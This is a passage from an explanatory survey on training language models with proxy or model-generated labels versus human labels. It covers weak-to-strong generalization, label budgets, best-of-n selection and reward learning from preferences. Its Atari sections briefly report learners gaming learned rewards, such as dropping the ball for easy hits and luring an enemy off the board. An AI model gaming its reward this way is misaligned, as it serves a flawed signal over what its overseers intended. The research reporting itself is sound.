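Most of the gain from model-generated data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on helpfulness and the first hundred spent on summaries. Spending more sometimes made results worse. At $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further examples added little new information because one small model wrote them all and one judge labelled them.

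The 10,000 human comparisons that put two of the three models ahead on helpfulness cost $13,000. On summaries, human data still did worse than model-made data at that price. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data and 72 per cent with at most $1,000 of model-made data.

Banerjee and colleagues fixed the total budget at $13,000 and spent 95 to 99 per cent of it on human data and the rest on model-made data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, it did worse than either source alone, with win rates between 52 and 56 per cent.

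| Split of $13,000 (helpfulness) | Human comparisons | Model-made comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% human, 5% model-made | 9,500 | about 63,700 |
| 99% human, 1% model-made | 9,900 | about 12,700 |

Even when nearly all of the budget goes to human labels, the model-made labels it buys still outnumber them. The mixtures also had no cases with both kinds of label, which PPI needs. Without such cases, training could not measure the judge's errors, and it weighted both kinds of label equally. By contrast, the routing method of Xu and colleagues had people relabel the pairs whose AI labels were doubtful and counted each human label four times, and it improved the learner. The failed mixtures are therefore evidence against pooling labels, but only weak evidence against using a few human labels to correct many others. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether small amounts of targeted human data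 would raise the point at which model-made data stops helping.

The results have other limits. The trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the model that wrote the data was as small, so a stronger writer might have led to better results. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, measured quality, and it may share preferences with the AI judge that labelled the model-made data. Two of the researchers checked gpt-oss-20b on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 per cent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance, so it is hard to say what a higher win rate on summaries means to a reader.

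"Human data" also varies widely in quality. One dataset used Reddit comment scores as a proxy for preferences, but those scores reflect jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness. All three models trained on it were worse than before training. In the best human source, annotators compared an assistant's responses under explicit guidelines. If the newspaper used clicks on published summaries in place of the editor's labels, the clicks might mislead in the same way as the Reddit scores.

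### Dividing a budget between answers and preferences

The newspaper also has to decide what to ask the editor for. A full grade takes her ten minutes, while a comparison is quicker but gives less information. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between the two using a method called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL).

Their preferences are of an unusual kind. Two AI models each guess the correct answer, and the person picks the closer guess. If two judges give a summary 60 and 70, the editor would only have to say which mark is nearer to her own. The guesses count as free, a preference costs 1 unit and a correct answer costs c units. A correct answer also settles the preference, since anyone can then see which guess was closer. With a budget of B units, the constraint is

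c × (number of correct answers) + (number of preferences) ≤ B.

The method has four steps:

1. Collect correct answers for a first batch of cases, and use them to estimate how much each kind of label would reveal about the quantity of interest.
2. For every remaining case, set the probabilities of buying a correct answer, a preference or nothing. Choose them to minimise the variance of the final estimate within the budget.
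3. Buy the labels according to these probabilities.
4. Combine everything into one estimate, giving more weight to correct answers from cases that were unlikely to get one.

The probability of requesting a human label can vary by case, so the method requests more labels where the two guesses and the features of the case suggest that a label will be informative. It is designed to make a final estimate more precise, not to correct individual labels as the routing rules for training data do.

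Dong and colleagues prove that some correct answers are needed whenever they contain information that preferences lack. As the share of these answers goes to zero, the variance grows without limit. For example, if the two guesses are 60 and 70, a preference for 70 shows only that the editor's mark is above 65. The mark could be 66 or 95, and no number of such preferences would show which.

They also give a condition under which preferences are worth buying. Let e₁ be the information available from a correct answer, e₂ from a preference together with the free guesses, and e₃ from the guesses alone. If the newspaper ignores the features of each case and fixes only the overall shares, the best split includes some preferences whenever

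c > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

With invented values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the editor can pick the nearer mark in two minutes, a full grade takes five times as long as a preference, and the newspaper should collect some of each. If she has to read the whole article either way, a preference might take eight minutes. The ratio would then be 1.25, and the condition would give no reason to collect preferences.

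One experiment used PCAL to estimate how politeness varies with hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the guesses, and in the main test a correct answer cost 100 times as much as a preference. Over 100 repetitions, PCAL gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on correct answers, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

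The researchers computed the preferences in this test from the human ratings instead of asking people for them, so the preferences contained no mistakes beyond those in the ratings, and the researchers had to assume their price. A tired editor choosing between 60 and 70 would be less reliable. PCAL also estimates only a few numbers, such as the effect of hedging on politeness, and Dong and colleagues did not use it to train a language model. A training loss is an average over examples, so a similar correction could in principle apply to it, but a network has billions of weights to estimate from the same few answers. The first batch alone would be a problem for the newspaper, because working out the split in the politeness test took 1,000 correct answers, five times as many as the editor can give.

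## How a learner can make fewer errors than the proxy that labelled its data

A learner trained only on a proxy's labels can sometimes make fewer errors than the proxy, because it learns the main pattern in the labels but fails to reproduce some of the mistakes. When the learner is the more capable model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. At the newspaper, a large language model trained on the small model's grades might match the editor's judgment of summaries more closely than the small model does. Whether it does depends on which mistakes the proxy makes and which of them the learner can copy.

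### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models did not yet exist, so they put a small model in the human's place:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new cases.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling for the performance gap recovered.

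The largest model had used about ten million times as much computing in pre-training as the smallest. The results of plain fine-tuning differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With larger learners |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak proxies, often over 50% for the largest learners | Rises |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest proxies, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Falls |
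| Human preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

The last row is the closest to the newspaper's problem and has the worst results. Those results improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the learner first trained on the text of the conversations and answers, without the preferences. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the share to between 30 and 40 per cent, but finding that moment required correct labels. For chess, a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next, worked better than going directly from the smallest model to the largest. The chain helped little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

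The extra term that raised recovery on language tasks rewards the learner for trusting its own confident answers. It replaces the proxy's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × proxy's probability + α × learner's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the proxy gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true and the learner gives it 80 per cent. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest learners, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now pushes the learner away from the proxy's label. Training on such targets raised the median recovered share from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest proxy and the largest learner. It also reinforces the learner's confident errors, and it slightly reduced recovery for smaller learners.

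Larger learners agreed with the proxy's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. A small model's mistakes are apparently hard for a large model to fit. Human mistakes may be easier to fit, because language models train on human writing and become good at predicting what people would say. Burns and colleagues also warned that their learners had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in pre-training. To test whether the effect depended on this, they used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for a model that had never trained on picture labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time and the learner 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent. The effect therefore does not depend on having seen such labels before.

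### Misfit and a right-angled triangle

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains the effect with geometry. Each possible grading rule is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two rules' grades. F is the editor's rule, W the proxy's and S the learner's. The learner can express only the rules in a set V, and training on the proxy's labels makes S the point of V nearest to W.

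Suppose that V also contains the editor's rule, F. If V is flat, like a plane, the shortest line from W to V meets it at a right angle. W, S and F then form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at S, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

(distance from W to F)² = (distance from S to F)² + (distance from W to S)².

The left-hand side is the proxy's error. On the right are the learner's error and the misfit, which is the average squared disagreement between the learner and the proxy. So

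learner's error = proxy's error − misfit.

The same result follows from algebra. Squaring W − F = (W − S) + (S − F) and averaging gives the two terms on the right plus twice the average of (W − S)(S − F). That last average must be zero, because otherwise moving S slightly along the line through S and F would bring it closer to W, and S is already the closest point in V. If V is not flat but contains every mixture of any two of its rules, the angle at S is at least 90 degrees, so the learner's error is at most the proxy's error minus the misfit.

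For example, let the editor's grade be 60 + 10a, where a is 1 for an accurate summary and −1 for an inaccurate one. The proxy gives accuracy too little weight. It also raises the grade for curly quotation marks (b = 1) and lowers it for straight ones (b = −1). Half the summaries are accurate, half have curly marks, and the two features are unrelated. The learner can use a but not b.

| | Grade | Average squared error |
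|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 60 + 8a + 3b | 2² + 3² = 13 |
| Learner | 60 + 8a | 2² = 4 |

The misfit is 3² = 9, which leaves 13 − 9 = 4. The learner has lost the quirk about quotation marks but kept the mistake about accuracy, because it can express that mistake.

A stronger model can be unable to express something a weaker one can because, in this theory, pre-training fixes each model's internal features, and fine-tuning changes only how the last layer combines them. Good features make the editor's standard easy to express, but not necessarily another model's quirks.

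In tests on artificial tasks and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. When Charikar and colleagues had the model with better features label data for the one with worse features, the misfit matched the learner's loss instead. Disagreement with the proxy is therefore a good sign only if the learner has the better features. A larger model does not always have better features. When pre-training data was scarce, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one.

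They also used the formula to choose between proxies. On one molecule dataset, they trained the same learner on labels from each of eight proxies and computed each proxy's error minus the misfit. The proxy with the lowest result, 0.90, also produced the best learner. That learner's actual error was 1.07, and in all eight cases the actual error was higher than the computed value, by 0.04 to 0.17. Such differences can arise when the learner cannot express the truth exactly. The newspaper could choose a proxy this way too, but it would need some of the editor's grades to estimate each proxy's error.

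The original theorem applies to numerical grades with squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, which covers verdicts such as "publish" or "reject".

### When the learner cannot express the truth

In practice, the editor's standard will seldom lie exactly within what the learner can express. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general result for squared error and a learner that finds the nearest rule in a flat set. Part of the proxy's error lies within that set, and the learner inherits it. The learner filters out the rest. But the learner also has an error of its own, the floor, which would remain even after training on unlimited correct labels. So

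proxy's error = inherited error + filtered error,

learner's error = inherited error + floor,

gain = filtered error − floor.

With the quotation marks, the inherited error was 4, the filtered error was 9, and the floor was 0. When the floor is above 0, misfit no longer measures the gain, because the learner drops everything in the proxy's labels that it cannot express, including the parts that were right.

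Li and Cai show with a small example that this can make the gain impossible to determine without human labels. In a newspaper version, each summary is long (u = 1) or short (u = −1), in bullet points (z = 1) or prose (z = −1), and playful (v = 1) or sober (v = −1). All combinations are equally common, and grades are measured from the average. The proxy's grade is 2u + z + v. The learner can express length and format but not tone, so it learns 2u + z. The editor may have either of two opposite tastes:

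| | She likes long, playful summaries: u/2 + v | She likes short, sober summaries: −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Learner's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Filtered error | 0 | 4 |
| Floor | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The learner does not pick up the proxy's preference for playful summaries. If she likes playful summaries, it has missed something true about her taste, but if she likes sober ones, it has avoided a serious mistake. The summaries, the proxy's grades, the learner's grades and the misfit of 1 are the same in both cases, so the newspaper cannot tell whether training the learner helped, however many summaries the proxy grades.

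A few human labels can settle the question. The gain equals

(average squared proxy grade) − (average squared learner grade) − 2 × (average of the editor's grade × the part of the proxy's grade that the learner dropped).

In the example this is 6 − 5 − 2 × the average of (her grade × v), and only the average is unknown. If her grades contained no noise, 200 random grades would estimate the gain with a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to easily distinguish −1 from 3. The method is closely related to the correction in prediction-powered inference, but it estimates the value of training the learner instead of the quality of the summaries.

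However, a learner's large gain over its proxy is not a reason to choose that proxy. Suppose a second proxy's grades are −2u + z − v, and the editor likes short, sober summaries. A learner trained on this second proxy has an error of 4.25, which is worse than the proxy's 3.25 but much better than the 8.25 of the learner that gained 3 points. Training on the average of the two proxies' grades gives a lower error than training on either alone. The error is 2.25 whichever taste the editor has, because the proxies' opposite mistakes about length cancel out. Human labels could be used to find which proxy should get more weight, and giving that proxy 5/8 of the weight and the other 3/8 reduces the error to 2, the lowest any weighting can achieve.

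### Proxies with human labels, or human labels alone

The newspaper could also skip the proxies and train the learner on the editor's labels alone. Li and Cai compare the two options in a simplified setting, in which every grading rule is linear, the inputs follow a normal distribution and the learner can express the truth. One learner trains on each proxy, and n human labels then decide how to weight these learners. The expected error is

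R + (σ² + R) · k/(n − k − 1),

where R is the error that would remain with the best possible weights, σ² is the variance of the noise in the human labels, and k is at most one less than the number of proxies. No method that uses only the human labels can achieve an average error below

σ² · D/n,

where D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of separate features a learner must get right to match the human's standard. With invented values of σ² = 1, R = 0.1, k = 4 and D = 50, and treating D as fixed although it changes somewhat with n:

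| Human labels | Proxies, weighted with the human labels | Human labels alone, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 460 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The proxies therefore help when some mixture of them comes close to the standard and human labels are few compared with the standard's complexity. As human labels accumulate, the error of the weighted proxies levels off at R, while the error from training on human labels can keep falling. The newspaper would not know R in advance. The formulas also leave out methods that use the human labels to retrain the learner itself. Those methods might do better than either option.

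One of the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues suggests that such combined methods are worth trying. Probes fitted to the activations of large models, using correct labels, reached an average accuracy of 72 per cent on a group of language tasks, and 78 per cent when the models had first trained on a weak proxy's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Training on the flawed labels had apparently made the right answer easier to read from the activations, so a small correction could recover it more often. A probe fitted to only 200 labels would probably gain less.

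### More proxy labels can mean more copied mistakes

In the examples so far, the learner improves on the proxy because it can express different rules. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a learner can also improve on a proxy that can express the same rules. In the paper, both are linear regressions with the same p parameters, trained until they fit their data exactly. The proxy learns from noisy labels, and the learner from the proxy's answers on m new inputs.

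If m is at least p, the learner has at least as many equations as unknowns. The only solution is the proxy's own weights, so the learner copies the proxy exactly, including its mistakes. If m is smaller than p, many sets of weights fit, and the training method picks the smallest set. That set keeps the part of the proxy's weights that lies along the m inputs and discards the rest.

In a two-parameter example, the inputs have variance 25 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The true weights are (3, 1), but the proxy has learned (3, −2), so its error is 25 × 0² + 1 × 3² = 9. The learner sees one input, (5, 1), which the proxy labels 3 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 13. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit this label, (2.5, 0.5), and its error is 25 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5² = 6.5. If the proxy labelled a second input in a different direction, only (3, −2) would fit both labels, and the learner's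 error would rise to 9.

The learner's error depends heavily on the choice of input. From the input (1, 1), the learner would get (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 156.5, because it discards most of the proxy's information about the first coordinate. The theorems concern averages over random inputs in problems with many parameters. These inputs vary mostly along the high-variance directions, so the learner tends to keep more of the proxy's weights there and less in the low-variance directions, where noise can dominate. If all directions have equal variance, the learner keeps the same share of the signal as of the noise, and with a fixed noise level and a large number of parameters, it gains nothing.

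Zeinalpour and Najafi work out which values of m help when the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−α). If α = 1.5, the 100th direction has a thousandth of the variance of the first.

| Number of proxy labels | Variance falls slowly (α between 1 and 2) | Variance falls faster (α between 2 and about 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A small fixed number, low noise | Loss at one label, gain above a threshold | No gain |
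| A fixed fraction of p, below 1 | Gain at every fraction | Gain only above a critical fraction |
| p or more | Exact copy | Exact copy |

With more noise, the values of m that help can split into two ranges, one at a few labels and one at a sizeable fraction of p.

They also study a learner with more features than the proxy. It still copies the proxy exactly if it has more than p features and more than p labels. If it has fewer labels than features, only an intermediate number of labels helps. If it has fewer features than labels, it needs enough features to gain anything, and extra labels do no harm.

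A language model has billions of parameters and is not a linear regression, so the newspaper can't use these thresholds to decide how many grades to buy. There is some evidence of the same pattern in language models, though. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more proxy-labelled examples eventually removed the learner's advantage. This effect might partly explain the decline that Banerjee and colleagues saw when they spent more on model-made data, although they suggested a different cause.

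### Stopping before the copy is complete

Limiting the training time can have a similar effect to limiting the labels. A network usually learns the strongest patterns in its data first and reproduces the proxy's finer mistakes later. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a very wide network in which only the last layer trains. By time t, the learner has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the proxy's labels, where ψ is the pattern's strength. At t = 5, it has learned 99 per cent of a pattern of strength 1 and only 5 per cent of a pattern of strength 0.01. At t = 500, it has learned at least 99 per cent of both, and with unlimited time it reproduces the proxy.

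They also find that the learner's error cannot be lower than the square of the proxy's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A proxy with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a learner with an error of 0.01. For a target made of one simple kind of pattern, stopping training at the right time brings the learner's error within a constant factor of this limit. The learner may not get this close when the target mixes simple and complex patterns, because each kind needs a different stopping time. These results rest on an approximation that closely matched simulations.

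In networks that learn new features, the learner can also correct the proxy's labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies data in which some examples contain an easy clue to the right answer, some a hard clue and some both. The proxy can use only the easy clue, so it is right half the time when only the hard clue is present. Suppose the newspaper's proxy detects misspelt names but not misattributed quotations. Many careless summaries contain both faults, and the proxy gives them low grades. A learner trained on those grades can learn that misattributed quotations also go with low grades, and then mark down a summary that has a misattributed quotation but no misspelt names. This requires enough summaries with both faults.

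Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the learner can reach almost no error on new cases while it still disagrees with some of the proxy's labels. In their experiments, training the learner until it agreed with all the labels raised its error back to nearly the proxy's level. With less data, a learner that fits every label may do well or badly, depending on how much data it has.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the proxy's labels cannot show it. On the 2023 preference task, large learners with small proxies often began to worsen before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on that task, and 15 points more on language tasks. The newspaper could use the editor's labels to watch for this moment, but even with all 200 it could probably detect only a large decline, not the exact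 peak.

### Averaging out independent mistakes

When the labels come from many people, a learner can also outperform them because they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next move in online chess games, and trained each one only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500.

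They did so only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output nearly every time. Suppose that in a position 40 per cent of players find the best move and the others spread their choices evenly over six worse moves, 10 per cent each. A model that imitates these frequencies plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move, in effect taking a majority vote, plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, copying the frequencies can never beat the best player in the data, because the model's average result is the average of the players' results.

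For the model limited to players rated 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the share of best moves from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players lose games through occasional blunders that other players would not make in the same position.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since players in that dataset chose more similar moves in common positions. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three datasets. They also stress that averaging removes errors but does not show that a model can find ideas the experts could not, for which search against a judge may be more promising.

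A learner has less to average when a single proxy labels its data. If the newspaper's judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair of summaries, querying it again adds no information. The learner can average only over similar summaries on which the proxy makes different mistakes, or over several proxies whose mistakes differ.

### Mistakes that the learner inherits

Choosing the most common answer increases errors when most labellers share a mistake, as with the vote among three copies of a proxy. If most chess players blunder in a position, a model that always plays the most common move will blunder there every time. A learner also inherits a proxy's preference for longer summaries, because length is an easy pattern to learn, and a larger learner or more proxy labels may not remove it. Training on the proxy's labels also doesn't remove a consistent mistake that the proxy has copied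 from the editor.

Some shared mistakes come from a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. In a standard example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier may learn to recognise the background. The exceptions, such as cows in the desert, form the minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when this group's share of the data the proxy learned from differs from its share of the data the proxy labels for the learner.

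In their model, the learner represents such background features more simply than the proxy does. If the two shares are equal, the learner always makes fewer errors than the proxy once it has enough labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Experiments with image classifiers were consistent with this.

The newspaper is likely to face such a mismatch. Suppose that long summaries were usually inaccurate when the editor graded her 200, and only 5 per cent of the 200 were both long and accurate. The proxy learned to treat length as a sign of inaccuracy. If the writing system improves until 40 per cent of its summaries are long and accurate, many of the summaries the proxy labels will be of the kind it labels least reliably, and the learner will train on those labels.

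Liu and colleagues propose training the learner a second time, on only the cases where it is most confident and with a loss function that tolerates wrong labels better. The method does not require anyone to identify the minority group, and it consistently improved on ordinary training across several image datasets and ten pairs of models when the two shares differed widely. But because it selects cases by the learner's confidence, it may not help where the learner has become confident in the proxy's mistake. The newspaper could check for this by having the editor grade a few long, accurate summaries.

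## How a learner can outperform the people who judge it

A learner can produce better work than the people it learned from if it copies their judgements instead of their performance. An editor whose own summaries average 75 for quality can still recognise one that deserves 90. If a proxy learns to recognise such summaries too, the writing system can generate many summaries and keep those the proxy scores highly.

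Imitation alone does not usually let a learner outperform the human it copies. It aims to reproduce an expert's behaviour, not to discover better strategies (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). The chess models that beat the players they imitated averaged out the players' scattered mistakes. Searching for outputs that score well doesn't depend on the humans' mistakes being scattered.

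### Keeping the best of 16

The simplest search needs no further training. A model that imitates the editor writes 16 summaries of an article, the proxy scores them, and the newspaper keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that quality, meaning the grade the editor would give, is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy's score. The proxy then picks the better of two summaries about 70 per cent of the time, as in the opening example.

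If quality and score are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the highest of 16 independent scores is 1.77 on average. With a correlation of 0.6 between score and quality, a summary that scores s has an expected quality of 0.6 × s. The chosen summary is therefore, on average, 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations better than the imitator's typical output. If the editor's own summaries average 75 with a standard deviation of 8, the chosen ones average 83.5, a grade that only about one in seven of hers would reach.

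She could do better still by writing 16 summaries herself and choosing the best, which would gain 1.77 standard deviations, but this would take her 16 times as long. The table shows the expected gain for other numbers of drafts and other proxies:

| Drafts | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
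| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

A poor proxy needs far more drafts to achieve the same gain. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts with a proxy whose correlation is 0.3 gains less than picking the best of 16 with one whose correlation is 0.6.

The calculation assumes that the imitator is as good as the editor on average. If its typical summary is half a standard deviation worse than hers, its lead shrinks to 0.56 standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that the drafts differ, since picking the best of 16 near-copies gains almost nothing. Finally, the correlation has to hold among summaries of the same article. A proxy could reach 0.6 across a whole newspaper just by detecting which articles are easy to summarise, but that would be useless for choosing between drafts.

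The least secure assumption is that the relation between score and quality stays the same at the highest scores. The editor graded mostly ordinary summaries, so the proxy has little data on how she would grade extreme ones, and beyond some point, searching further for high-scoring summaries makes the results worse.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model has the same aim as choosing among drafts, but the trained system no longer has to write 16 drafts each time.

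### Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration with language models, on almost the same task as the newspaper's. The researchers first trained models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. Contractors then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and the summariser learned from their choices through a reward model.

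When contractors compared summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback with those Reddit users had written, they preferred the model's 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large but trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Its summaries tended to be longer than the Reddit users', but after adjusting for length, people still preferred them about 65 per cent of the time.

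The result also shows that judgements contain information that imitation misses. One way to score a summary is by how likely the imitation model is to write it. On pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained models, this score agreed with the contractors' choices no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed about 62 per cent of the time. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, also fell to about 50 per cent on these pairs.

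However, the model outperformed the Reddit users who wrote the summaries, probably in a hurry, and not the contractors who judged it, who did not write competing summaries. The training comparisons alone took thousands of hours of contractors' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries for a model to imitate. So the experiment shows that a learner can surpass the writers it first imitated, but does not show whether it would have surpassed a careful editor.

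### Demonstrations and judgements in Atari games

A game's score measures performance independently of the judges. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained a system to imitate an expert game tester. They then used the comparison loop from 2017 to train a reward model on up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A person would need about nine hours to make that many comparisons at the assumed rate of 750 an hour. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead.

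With only about 1,000 comparisons, the system beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Beating the human was harder:

| Game | Human's average score | Learner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 |
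| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues consider the learner superhuman only at Pong, where the human was losing, and Enduro, which the human played relatively poorly. The Breakout results varied a lot between runs. In games the human played well, the learner performed far worse than the human.

These scores come from runs that used the program's comparisons. People's comparisons gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The learner can only search for what its judges reward, even when they mean to reward something else, and in Pong and Breakout the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. As a result, the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart.

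### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

A learner can also surpass every example it has seen if it works out why some examples are better than others. Suppose the editor ranks three summaries, with four, two and one factual errors, from worst to best. A reward that falls with each error fits her ranking, and searching for high reward leads the learner to summaries with no errors, which she was never shown. But if the better summaries were also longer, the learned reward could favour length instead, as in the toy reward model.

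Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they ranked 12 recordings of a partly trained system by score. They trained a network to give higher total reward to the better recording in each pair, using short clips to get more training examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new player on that reward alone.

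In seven of the eight games, the new player beat the best recording. It scored 221 on Breakout, where the best recording had 32, and 587 on Enduro, where the best had 84. On Hero it scored 0, while the best recording had 13,235. These are the best of three training runs for each game. The largest gain, from 800 to 32,346 on Q*bert, is weak evidence of extrapolation because the learned reward did not track the true score well there. The player had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

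T-REX also tolerated imperfect judges. When online workers ranked the recordings, their majority choices were right for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and the learner still beat the recordings in five of eight games. A separate test used correctly ranked recordings of novice human players instead of the system's own, and the learner beat the best human recording in three of five games.

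A ranking helps because it rules out rewards that fit the examples alone. A reward of zero for everything fits any examples, since it makes all behaviour equally good, but it doesn't fit a ranking that places one recording above another. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, show that in an idealised setting each random comparison halves the remaining range of possible rewards, so seven comparisons remove 99 per cent of the original range. Their method, D-REX, doesn't need a person to rank the recordings. It trains an imitator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse.

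They also prove a condition that guarantees a learner will beat its demonstrator. For suitably scaled rewards, it is

V* − V_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

V* is the highest total reward anyone could earn, and V_D is the demonstrator's average. The term d measures how far the learner's behaviour differs from the best behaviour, and e is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

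For example, suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term is 10. Even with d = 0, the guarantee then covers only demonstrators whose total is below 90. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.5 in a single situation, the last term is 100 and the guarantee covers no demonstrators. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is consistent with the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues, where the learner surpassed the human only in games that the human played badly.

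### Is judging easier than doing?

These methods assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. It names yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging an answer requires knowing the correct one, which is the whole task. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes evaluating easier than answering, because people can follow an explanation more easily than they can devise one.

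*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why judging an answer can be easier than producing one. One is that recognising a name in a list is easier than remembering it. Another is computational, since a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. In matters of taste, language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any judge can become a producer by testing candidates until one passes, so the difference between the two tasks is the amount of search required. If one draft in 16 is good enough, the search is short, but if only one in a billion is, even a perfect judge is of little use until training has made good drafts more common. Where no exact check exists, as with most writing, selecting by score raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular output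 is good.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how often a system writes a good answer but a weak judge fails to pick it. Suppose that for 90 articles in 100, at least one of the 16 drafts is publishable, but the proxy picks a publishable draft for only 70. The gap is 20 percentage points, and a better proxy could close it without any improvement in the writing.

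### Why train a judge first?

It is less obvious why a developer should turn comparisons into a reward model before training the learner. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the learner trains on the comparisons themselves. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but the score of an output is now

β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

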